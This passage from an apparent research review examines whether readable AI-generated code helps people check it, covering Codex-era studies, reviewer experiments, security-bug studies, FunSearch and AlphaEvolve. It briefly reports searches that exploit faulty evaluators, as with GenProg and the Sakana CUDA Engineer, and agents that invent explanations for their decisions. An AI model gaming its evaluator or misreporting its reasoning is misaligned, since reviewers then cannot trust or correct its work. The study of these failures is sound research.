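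Li and colleagues examined programs that had passed every test, one for each of 50 problems. On the problem set used for Codex, 30% of these programs were wrong, and on another popular set 60% were. For their own problems they generated many more tests, about 200 per problem on average, which cut the share of wrong programs from 62% to 4%.

AlphaCode still relied on search. It wrote up to a million candidate programs for a problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests. It then grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. Li and colleagues thought this search was feasible because the model's training largely confined it to the kind of code people write. By learning from human code, AlphaCode avoided most of the tangled programs that Flint expected a search to find.

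Language models weakened the claim that search does nothing to protect untested properties, because they imitate programmers and not because their code is readable. GenProg could remove a safety check that no test required. Programmers seldom do that, so a model that imitates them should seldom do it either. But the model also copies habits that may not suit the user. When Sobania and colleagues typed only "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed the description and wrote a function for making change with American coins, which was a sensible guess but would be wrong for someone who uses euros.

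The worry about many rounds of change applied less directly to Codex, which wrote a function in a single pass. But if a programmer accepts a flawed suggestion, it becomes part of the text that Codex continues. Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when a programmer accepts one suggestion after another, though their results suggest that one accepted bug could make another more likely.

Readable code also can't make further testing complete, but a person can sometimes supply what is missing. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which people gave a model up to four one-sentence hints on each of 50 problems. The model solved 30% of the problems alone, 55% after one hint and over 65% after four. One request was to count the most common words in a collection, and the examples showed that the user wanted only the top four. The model missed this,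 but a person noticed and pointed it out.

Khlaaf and colleagues thought Codex was too weak to design something like an aircraft's software, which limited the harm it could do in 2022. This reassurance could not last as models improved.

### Humanlike text from an unhumanlike process

When a colleague writes a comment about century years, a reviewer may reasonably infer that the colleague thought about them. Sceptics doubted that a reviewer could infer the same of a language model. They thought a model could learn which tokens tend to go together without understanding what they mean, so a very unhumanlike process could produce humanlike text.

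*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* gave this view some experimental support. The researchers tested a model with 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They asked it to predict a correct program's output for a given input. The model could write working programs, but its accuracy on this task never exceeded 29%. It was right 16.4% of the time when it saw only the code, and 28.6% when it saw a description and two worked examples but no code. Adding the code to the description and examples lowered its accuracy to 24.6%. The researchers concluded that the model was in some sense not really reading the code.

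Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on tasks built from simple steps, such as making text lowercase or removing every third character. A person who can program two such steps in a row can normally program ten, but each extra step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Five extra steps would therefore reduce it to a thirty-second of its previous level or less.

Newer models have made some of this evidence outdated. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models mostly on solutions to hard contest problems, without letting them run code. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the output correctly 93.0% of the time on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones. With reasoning off, the figures were 46.2% and 32.9%. So good models can now work out what many programs do, but the same model may do well or badly depending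 on its settings, and a reader can't tell from a tidy function whether the model that wrote it could do this well.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models rely on familiar patterns. They gave 11 models the formal rules of a small programming language and, in some tests, swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. Accuracy was up to 90% under the normal rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the symbols changed meaning or the programs became more complex. People would also make mistakes if plus meant minus, so this doesn't prove that the models lack understanding, but it does suggest caution about code in which a familiar name has an unusual meaning.

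One reply to the sceptics is that this matters little, because people can check the output whatever produced it. A program behaves the same way whether a person, an evolutionary search or a language model wrote it. A proof that it sorts every list is equally valid in each case, and people could confirm that Hillis's networks worked without understanding how they came about.

That reply is right when somebody has a good specification. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) proposes a system for cases where there is only an informal description. A language model writes 100 candidate programs and, separately, a set of candidate specifications to check them against. The computer can then test the programs, but the model may misread the description in the same way both times, much as Philipp's agents could write code and tests that shared a mistake.

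Knowing how the model works also helps people with limited time decide where to look for errors. If they expect Codex to make the same mistakes as a human programmer, they may see it handle two steps correctly and then accept a seven-step function without checking it closely.

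## How programmers check readable code: experiments from 2022 to 2026

In 2021, Chen and colleagues warned that programmers might rely too much on Codex and called for experiments on how to keep people vigilant, across a range of user abilities, tools and tasks. Researchers began to publish such experiments the following year. The early ones used models that wrote short functions and made many mistakes, so their error rates are out of date, but their findings about users' habits may be less so.

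### Al Madi's eye-tracking experiment

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), 21 computer science students wrote a text-based Minesweeper game in Python. Each student worked for 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with another person. With the human partner, students spent half the time typing the code (driving) and half watching and commenting (navigating). An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and 15 of the recordings were good enough to use. Five programmers later rated 20 extracts of the code for readability without knowing how the students had produced them.

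| Average | With Copilot | Driving | Navigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, from 0 to 4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Looks at each token | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Time looking at each token | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Lines of code in equal time | 19 | 11 | 15 |

The study found statistically significant differences in how participants looked at the code, but not in its readability. Al Madi also saw some students accept Copilot's suggestions with little or no inspection, as one would expect if they relied too much on the tool. He advised programmers to beware of complacency.

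Part of the gap has less worrying explanations. Students had more code to look at when they used Copilot, so they had less time for each piece. People who type their own code also have to look at it while they type. The comparison with navigating avoids the typing problem, and there the gap in looking time was 12%. But navigators had a partner to talk to, which may have drawn their attention to particular lines.

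The experiment also used only students, one task and an early model. Above all, Al Madi did not count the bugs students missed, so nobody can tell whether the shorter looks were careless or long enough.

### Insecure answers and confident programmers

Researchers could measure the results of poor checking more directly by looking at security bugs. Pearce and colleagues had already found that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions contained security bugs in situations where such bugs were likely. But they tested the tool on its own, and a programmer can reject or repair a bad suggestion.

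In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested how well people did this. They gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. Of these, 33 chosen at random could question a Codex assistant and copy its answers, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the share of answers in which the researchers found no security mistakes.

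| Task | Language | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the smaller group had only 14 people, so each counts for seven percentage points. On the message-signing task, one of the 33 people with the assistant gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' experience and security training, the effect of the assistant fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

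The directory task shows how a readable answer could mislead. The function had to open files inside a directory called `/safedir` and refuse all others. The assistant's code often checked that the requested path began with `/safedir`, which looks correct. But two dots in a path mean "go up one level", so `/safedir/../private` passes the check and leads outside the directory. Anyone who knows this can see the flaw quickly. One participant noticed that the assistant's first function had no restriction, asked for one, received this check and accepted it.

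On every task, participants with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure than participants without it. Among those with the assistant, participants who trusted it more tended to do worse. On the directory task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. One participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". Using library functions makes code look professional but is little evidence that it is secure, and several insecure answers to the signing task came from the assistant's choice of library.

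This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes. People who knew more about security may have both distrusted the assistant and written better code. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, while those with experience copied 7%. Perry and colleagues report that 87% of the secure answers needed significant edits to the assistant's code, so participants usually had to know enough to change it.

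Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a smaller effect in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for managing a shopping list in C, a language in which small mistakes with memory can let an attacker take over a program. Half the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together, without knowing which group it came from.

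The researchers concluded that assisted students produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than unassisted students did. The 10% is relative, so if unassisted students made 10 such bugs per thousand lines, the test was meant to rule out a rate above 11 for assisted students. The researchers borrowed this margin from medical trials and acknowledged that software security has no agreed standard. Assisted students also wrote about 13% more code, so even with the same number of bugs per line, they would have had more bugs overall.

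About 63% of the bugs in the assisted students' programs were in code the students had written themselves, and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. One student submitted a suggested function that turned a shopping-list item into text. It passed the basic tests, but it copied the item's name into a fixed amount of space without checking that the name would fit. The limit was elsewhere in the file, so someone could have read the whole function without seeing anything wrong.

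Several differences between the experiments may explain their different results:

- Three of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing particular facts about cryptography or file paths, while Sandoval and colleagues' students mostly had to handle memory carefully.
- Perry and colleagues' participants could copy a complete answer from a separate panel. Sandoval and colleagues limited each suggestion to 64 tokens, or a few lines, which a student may find easier to check.
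- Two weeks left more time for checking than two hours.
- Perry and colleagues counted secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs in relation to the amount of code.

The choice of language probably matters too, because Perry and colleagues' one task in C was the one where the assistant did no clear harm. Their assistant often answered that task in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. Sandoval and colleagues used a weaker model, which makes their milder result more surprising, unless weaker suggestions kept students alert. The two experiments differed in all of these ways, so we can't tell from them which differences mattered.

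### Comments and adoption

Neither security experiment varied how readable the suggestions were. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, came closer by varying whether the code had comments. They recruited participants online who had JavaScript experience and kept 173 of 251 responses, after removing people who made little effort or probably looked for help elsewhere. Each participant spent up to ten minutes on one of five programming puzzles, then received a solution from GPT-4 and could use as much of it as they liked to improve their own. About half saw a solution with comments.

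The researchers measured how similar each final program was to GPT-4's, ignoring comments and spacing, rather than asking people whether they trusted the code. Participants who saw comments used more of GPT-4's code. The researchers had expected comments to matter less to experienced programmers, who can follow code without them, but expertise made no significant difference to the effect.

All of GPT-4's solutions were correct, so using more of them was sensible. The comments may have helped participants understand the code well enough to see that it worked, or may just have made it look more professional. Either would raise adoption. The commented and uncommented solutions also came from separate requests to GPT-4, so they may have differed in more than their comments.

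Appearance may have played a part. Li, Treude and Turel cite an earlier study by Börstler and Paech in which programmers found code with comments more readable, regardless of how good the comments were. In Fry and colleagues' experiment on patches, the number of comments was barely related to whether people answered questions about the code correctly. If bad comments also raise adoption, the misleading comment in `is_leap_year` would make people more likely to accept that function.

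### Explanations for people who don't read code

A plain-language explanation matters most to people who can't read the program. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) studied marketing and sales professionals with no background in programming or data science. A language model wrote and ran code to analyse a television company's sales, then explained its methods and results. The researchers corrected the explanations by hand where necessary to match the code. They hid the code from participants and asked them to find shortcomings in the analysis.

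The study encouraged participants to be suspicious. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it, and the top three would receive a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, the ten participants in the first survey did not consistently find any of the flaws, and each missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

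Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. When asked to choose the values that would maximise the company's sales, the AI treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could control. When asked to explain sudden peaks in sales, its analysis left out holidays, which most of the marketers missed. They were better at spotting a wrong step than at noticing a missing one. This seriously limits how much faithful explanations can help, since an accurate account of what a program does may not mention a step it should have included.

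Virk and Liu then tested two changes with 18 new participants. They divided each explanation into clearly marked steps, and for half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000.

| Form of explanation | Participants who noticed that the AI tried only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
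| Marked steps | 8 of 9 |
| Marked steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The steps seem to have made the mistake easier to see, and the alternatives seem to have obscured it again. But on four of the other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin. Oddly, those flaws had little to do with the alternatives they were shown. Perhaps the list reminded them that the AI had made choices. With nine people in each group, this is only early evidence.

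Alternatives may be more useful to programmers, who can judge them. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers other ways the model could have written parts of the code, with explanations. People using it spent longer evaluating suggestions before accepting them. One participant who started with an ordinary assistant felt very confident about the resulting code, which contained security vulnerabilities. Participants using the tool were less likely to draw such mistaken conclusions.

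### Marking the doubtful parts

A tool can point to the parts of a program most likely to be wrong instead of explaining the whole program. An obvious method is to highlight the tokens the language model gave the lowest probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Each programmer worked on three short tasks for which Codex had written a flawed solution. One solution had no highlights, one highlighted the least probable tokens, and one highlighted the tokens a programmer would probably need to change.

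The probability highlights did not help. A token can be improbable because many others would work equally well. A programmer could call the leap-year function `is_leap_year`, `leap_year` or `check_leap`, so the model may give each of these harmless names a low probability. It may also give a wrong number a high probability. In the researchers' illustration, a line contained 1 where it needed −1, and the probability highlight fell on the function's name.

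Highlighting the tokens that probably needed changing did help participants finish faster and make more of their edits in the right places. However, the researchers chose the highlights by asking nine other programmers to correct the same three solutions, so participants were given something close to an answer key. The experiment shows that people make good use of accurate warnings, but not whether a tool could produce such warnings for code that nobody has checked.

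All three solutions contained errors, so Vasconcelos and colleagues also couldn't measure how highlighting affects confidence in correct code, or in a program whose only error isn't highlighted. Reviewers used to good warnings might stop checking the code that has no highlights.

### The same code with an AI label

Al Madi's students looked less closely at code when they worked with Copilot. They may have done so because they knew a machine had written it, or because of the code itself or the way they were working. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues separated these possibilities by showing people identical code with and without an AI label.

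The researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines and had up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before October 2021, and the researchers had added faults to it. In two of the four files, the researchers labelled certain passages as written by a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. They varied which files had labels, so the same passage was labelled for some reviewers but not for others.

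Reviewers spent longer looking at a passage when it had a label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. However, their eyes did not make shorter jumps between resting points, which usually indicate closer reading. In interviews, 20 of the 32 reviewers said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, while 12 said they had paid more attention to something in particular, such as whether the logic was correct.

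This is the opposite of what Al Madi found, but Al Madi's students were trying to finish a game and could move on by accepting a suggestion, while the practitioners only had to review. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task. The practitioners' extra attention may therefore be weak evidence of how people read such code, or whether they read it at all, when they are busy.

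Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and showed the request that had supposedly produced it. 14 reviewers used the request to work out what the code should do, which could account for some of the extra time. This is a sensible way to review, since a request is at least a rough specification. A reviewer who knows that someone asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin can check whether the code does that.

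Earlier studies, like the experiments on automated repair, found that people review code differently depending on who they think wrote it. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written a patch. Relying more on the tests is wise only if they are good enough to catch errors in the patch.

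Khojah and colleagues told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and did not count how many of the added faults participants found. Looking longer might have improved the reviews, or reviewers might just have taken more time to reach the same conclusions.

### Readability in newer models

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, published in May 2026, compares code from newer, much stronger models with code that people wrote before 2022. It covers 2,735 Python tasks, of which 1,735 were programming puzzles and 1,000 were functions from public software projects. The researchers gave each task to GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek V4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5.

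A statistical model scored each program's readability from features such as names, comments, line lengths and layout. In tests, it matched human judgements of whether code was readable about 77% of the time. The language models' code scored higher than the human version for 57% of the project functions and 51% of the puzzles. The overall difference was small, much as Al Madi had found with Copilot, but the programs were now far more reliable. About 95% of each language model's puzzle solutions passed all the tests.

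The researchers examined 1,000 pairs of programs, using the most readable machine-written version of each, and found that human and machine-written code was hard to read for different reasons. The less readable human programs often lacked needed comments or had an inconsistent style. The less readable machine-written ones were often more complicated than necessary and had comments that repeated the code. In one example, the comment "Check if the number is greater than 0" sits above a line that tests whether x is greater than 0. Such a comment makes a program look well documented but gives a reviewer nothing to check the code against.

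The researchers also compared the scores of solutions that passed and failed the tests, and found no significant difference (p = 0.27). This suggests that a wrong program from one of these models looks about as tidy as a correct one, although it doesn't prove that the average scores are identical. A reviewer would therefore learn very little about a program's correctness from its general neatness.

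Neatness is also a poor guide to how hard a program is to prove correct. Wong, Kothig and Lam (2022), in *Exploring the Verifiability of Code Generated by GitHub Copilot*, asked Copilot for six short functions and tried to verify them with Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. They succeeded with four. One of the failures was a clear 12-line function for splitting a number into its prime factors. The researchers believed it was correct, but Dafny kept timing out, even after they told it to assume some of the facts they were trying to prove. Their published specification was also too weak. It required only that the factors multiply to the original number, so a function that returned 18 as the only factor of 18 would have met it.

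An average score also hides differences between readers. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) studied beginners trying to understand code from language models. The researchers recorded 16 reports that the code was hard to read, 14 that its style was unfamiliar, four that it had too many comments and three that it had too few. Code that looks conventional to a professional may use features a beginner has never seen, and beginners are also the least able to tell whether the code is wrong.

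### Reviewing changes across many files

Most of these experiments used a single function or a short file. Coding agents now make changes across many files, and reviewers can understand every line without knowing whether the whole change does the right thing. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, asked 17 practitioners what made such changes hard to review. All of them regularly used AI tools and had reviewed changes to several files.

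The participants wrote down 64 difficulties, sorted them into four groups and voted on which were dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes, lack of control received five, and code quality and tool design received none. Participants complained that an agent presents every part of a change with the same confidence, even though some parts are much more likely to be wrong. An agent's weak points are also harder for a reviewer to learn than a colleague's, and when asked about an odd decision, the agent may invent an explanation.

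Heander and colleagues call the resulting problem one of trust calibration, meaning that reviewers need to match their effort to the risk of each part. A clumsy passage in a colleague's change sometimes shows where the colleague was struggling, but machine-written code looks equally polished throughout. This may make large reviews harder, because reviewers can either read every line with the same care, which is exhausting, or skim it all.

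Seven of the practitioners helped design a review tool that works at three levels. It first gives an overview of the change, with a guided explanation and diagrams. It then shows which files carry the most risk, judged partly by how often people have changed them. Finally, it divides the change into the smallest pieces that could be applied separately without breaking the program, and links each piece to the part of the request it is meant to satisfy. These links let reviewers compare the code with the request, which good names and comments can't do.

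The tool also includes a second language model that inspects the change and marks problems with red, yellow or green lights. Heander and colleagues point out that its verdicts are as hard to verify as the code. They want it to direct reviewers' attention without making the decision. However, a green light could easily encourage reviewers to skip the code it marks.

The evidence that the tool would work is thin. The researchers showed an animation of a prototype to 43 practitioners and asked for their opinions. Of these, 67% agreed that it would help them judge whether a change was trustworthy, and 63% expected reviews to take less effort. Nobody reviewed real code with it. (The survey had received 97 responses, but the researchers discarded 54 because a language model appeared to have written them.)

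Neither Heander and colleagues nor Khojah and colleagues measured how many faults people catch in code written by a current agent. The best measurements of what goes wrong when people accept machine-written code still come from the security experiments of 2022. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be subtler, and reviewers who seldom find anything may stop looking. The error rates from 2022 may therefore no longer apply, but they may not have fallen as much as the models' own error rates.

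### Separating reassurance from checking

An experiment on readability needs the same mix of correct and incorrect programs as one on trust in automated repair, and it also needs a readable and a less readable version of each program. To see why the mix matters, suppose reviewers see 100 functions, 10 of which are wrong, and accept more of the correct ones when given the readable versions.

| Version of the code | Correct functions accepted | Wrong functions accepted | Share of accepted functions that are wrong |
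|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 54 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 6.9% |
| Readable, and only reassuring | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 7.7% |
| Readable, and easier to check | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 2.7% |

An experiment that used only correct code would show the same increase, from 54 to 72, whether readability had reassured people or helped them check the code. Li, Treude and Turel's experiment has this limitation. An experiment that used only flawed code, such as Virk and Liu's, could show that people found more flaws, but not whether they had also become more suspicious of correct code. Whether readability reassures people or helps them check matters more if developers train models on human approval, because a model can gain approval either way.

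The other experiments did not isolate the effect of readability. In Al Madi's experiment, the amount of code and the way students worked also differed. The experiments by Perry and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues compared people with and without an assistant, so their results combine any effect of how the code looked with the effects of bad suggestions, time saved and web searches that people didn't make. Khojah and colleagues kept the code the same to isolate the effect of the label and the request that came with it, so they could not measure the effect of readability.

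Researchers have most of what they need for a better experiment. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposes asking programmers whether a piece of code contains an error, while varying its length, its complexity and whether a colleague or a model supposedly wrote it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom system that puts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code, so teachers know which bugs students should find. Gao and colleagues can make a model write more comments, clearer names or simpler code by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. But their method can also make the code less correct, so it would be safer to change only the names, comments and layout of finished programs.

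Park and colleagues came close to this design in an eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues summarise. People spent less time looking at code that followed a readability rule against putting loops and conditions inside one another. Whether the code was correct made no difference to how long they spent reviewing it. They may have understood the simpler code sooner, or they may have felt sure of it sooner. In another study Khojah and colleagues mention, people who looked longer at the faulty lines tended to find more bugs, so people could miss bugs in readable code if they spend less time on the lines that are wrong.

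## Evolutionary search returns with language models, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Joel Lehman, who had collected the stories of digital evolution described earlier in this report, and his colleagues proposed Evolution through Large Models, a system that keeps the evolutionary loop but has a language model make the mutations. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes that model as an intelligent mutation operator. The programs it produces look much like human code, but like the evolved programs of the 1990s, they survive because they score well. Such systems therefore show what readable text adds when the selection method stays the same.

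### How FunSearch works

The best-known early system was DeepMind's FunSearch. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) announced that the system had made progress on the cap set problem, an open question in mathematics. The problem concerns a grid of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be.

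People write most of the program, including a fixed skeleton and an evaluator. The skeleton sorts all the points by priority, then goes down the list and keeps each point that doesn't complete a line with two points already kept. The evaluator counts the points in the finished set. The search changes only the function that gives each point its priority.

If that function gives every point the same priority, and the skeleton takes the points in counting order, it keeps exactly the points made of 0s and 1s. In eight dimensions that is 2^8, or 256 points. To improve on this, FunSearch repeats four steps:

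1. It picks two high-scoring priority functions from its store of programs.
2. It shows them to the language model as versions one and two, and the model writes a third.
3. It runs the skeleton with the new function and discards the function if it doesn't work.
4. It adds the function to the store, along with its score.

The best function gave a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can confirm the result by checking 130,816 pairs. People can therefore trust the result without understanding the program that produced it, as with Hillis's sorting networks.

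### What a mathematician learned from the code

Reading the code was also useful in another way. Davis (2024), *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a sceptical review of FunSearch by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, calls this the most interesting part of the project. For large n, the biggest cap set has roughly γ^n points for some number γ. FunSearch raised the proven minimum for γ from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by finding a large "admissible set", which mathematicians can use to build cap sets in any number of dimensions.

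Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project and an expert on the problem, then read the winning function and noticed that it relied on a symmetry nobody had recognised before. When he limited the search to sets with that symmetry, the minimum rose to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. The best known maximum is 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved.

Davis points out that this could not have happened with an opaque system, though he gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit. Ellenberg was looking for an idea, and if he had misread the function, the evaluator would have shown that his idea didn't help. But someone who reads a program to decide whether it is safe usually has no such evaluator to correct a mistake.

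### What the language model contributed

Davis mainly complained that the model did very little mathematics. Its prompts didn't indicate that the functions had anything to do with cap sets. Millions of times, the model received two functions and wrote another like them, and the evolutionary loop selected among the results.

FunSearch's developers had also tried replacing the language model with a set of hand-written mutations while keeping everything else the same. Davis gives figures from FunSearch's best run in a search for a large admissible set, showing how far the best score was below the optimum.

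| Calls to the language model | Points below the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

With hand-written mutations, the search needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 points, but it eventually did better than the developers had expected. So the model mostly made the search faster, probably because its changes more often produced a working function worth trying.

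The readable text came from the model's training, since the score didn't reward clarity. Fawzi and Romera Paredes write that FunSearch favours short programs, which are easier to understand. Davis thought it plausible that the model preferred short code, but he had seen no evidence that it did.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centres

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, works on whole files. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Its prompts can also explain the problem and show how earlier programs scored. This matches what Yudkowsky expected in 2001, that a capable AI would make fewer changes and put more thought into each, although he also expected such an AI to give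 up evolution.

One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps decide which machine in a Google data centre should run each job. A machine that has run out of processors can't take another job even if it has plenty of memory left, so that memory is stranded. AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in use and evolved a better one, which scores each machine as

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other aims. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

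| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |
| 4 processors, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The last two terms of the formula penalise lopsided use, so the third machine ranks last. The first two terms favour machines with a lot of room, so the rule ranks the first machine above the second, even though the job would fill the second exactly and strand nothing there. A reader can work out this ranking from the formula, but not why it saves capacity across a whole data centre. Google learned that by testing the rule in a simulator, then on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and finally on its real machines. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

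Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, credits the rule's human-readable code with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". Novikov and colleagues write that Google chose the rule over one learned by a neural network because of these qualities and its better performance. A short formula is easier to inspect than a network, but the paper's evidence for interpretability is the code itself, whereas it supports the 0.7% with measurements.

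That code misleadingly calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, although a residual is normally what is left over. Since smaller values score better, an engineer who trusted the names would conclude that the rule gives better scores to machines that will be nearly full, when it actually gives them to machines that will still have plenty of room. A careful reader can correct the mistake by checking the definitions a few lines above the formula.

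Google also limited the damage a bad rule could do, with a safeguard that would work equally well if the rule were unreadable. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a mistake would waste capacity but would not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

In another project, AlphaEvolve made part of a language model 32% faster by editing compiler-generated code that developers don't normally edit. Google compared each version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. So reviewers can check hard-to-read code if they have enough time and the original to compare it with.

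AlphaEvolve's users can also have a language model grade programs for simplicity and include the grade in the score. This is a more flexible version of the old penalty for length, but it selects for programs that the model rates as simple, which may not be the ones people understand best.

### Herrmann and Pallez on the bin-packing rules

FunSearch also evolved rules for bin packing. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025), by two French scheduling researchers, examines how understandable these rules are. The task in the study is to pack items into as few equal-sized bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives without knowing what will come next. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that can hold it.

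One FunSearch rule, c12, is for bins of size 150 and items between 20 and 100. It is a list of eleven cases that score a bin by how much space the item would leave. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and two partly filled bins can hold it, with 75 and 100 units free. Best fit chooses the first and leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because the smallest item is 20. c12 rates the second bin higher, since the 40 units left there may still be useful.

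Herrmann and Pallez simplified c12 to a rule with two thresholds. If an item would leave no more than 7 units in some bin, it goes into the fullest such bin. Otherwise it goes into the first bin where it would leave more than 21. Five of c12's eleven cases have no effect on what it does, so code that is easy to read can still be bloated. The simplified rule used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of trials and differed by less than two bins in the rest. Both used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

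A second rule, c14, is only four lines long but much harder to understand. It gives each bin a score from its free space and the size of the item, and then runs this line:

```
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

The line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Any Python programmer can tell what it does, but it is hard to see why a bin's neighbour should matter. Herrmann and Pallez could not work this out from the code alone, so they ran experiments. They compared c14's choices with those of a simple rule that always picks the emptiest bin in use. They found that c14 opened a new bin whenever the simple rule would have left less than about 20 units free, a threshold that does not appear in the code.

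They concluded that studying c14 was no different from studying a black box. Hillis had the same difficulty with his sorting programs, even though he could read every line. The language model made each step of c14 look like ordinary code, but the search kept that combination of steps because it scored well, and no programmer had a reason for it.

They asked whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit, a demanding standard that many rules written by people would fail. There were also only two of them, though they had more relevant expertise than most engineers would.

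They also studied a rule from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, which evolves an English description of each idea alongside the code. They found the rule less opaque than c14 but still hard to explain. Its comments don't always help. According to one comment, a term is there "to penalize large bins", but that term adds 0.5 to the score of bins with a lot of free space, and the rule picks the bin with the highest score.

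Herrmann and Pallez then turned the two thresholds into their own rule, with values anyone can adjust for different items. On the items c12 had evolved for, it used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average. A version for c14's items beat c14 by 0.12%. Choosing the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop. The comparison on other kinds of items was less fair, because they adjusted their own rule for each kind but didn't evolve new versions of c12 and c14.

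They take this as evidence against the claim that FunSearch's programs contain interesting ideas. But they reached the new rule by simplifying c12, so its readable code helped them. They also acknowledge that knowing in advance that something better than best fit existed helped. In their milder slides from July 2025, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez call the rules interpretable, though perhaps not easily.

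Understanding c12 also showed where it would fail. The rule leaves gaps for later items to fill, which helps only if many more items arrive. With fewer than about 90 items, it does worse than best fit. FunSearch had evolved it on sets of 120 items, so its score did not reflect this weakness. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five rules made by language models on a much wider range of problems, and Herrmann and Pallez report that many of the rules worked well only on a narrow group of problems.

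### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

A search can also exploit a fault in its evaluator, as GenProg's patches did. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors. The system's evaluator was supposed to check that each new kernel produced the same output as the original code, then time it. The company reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the original.

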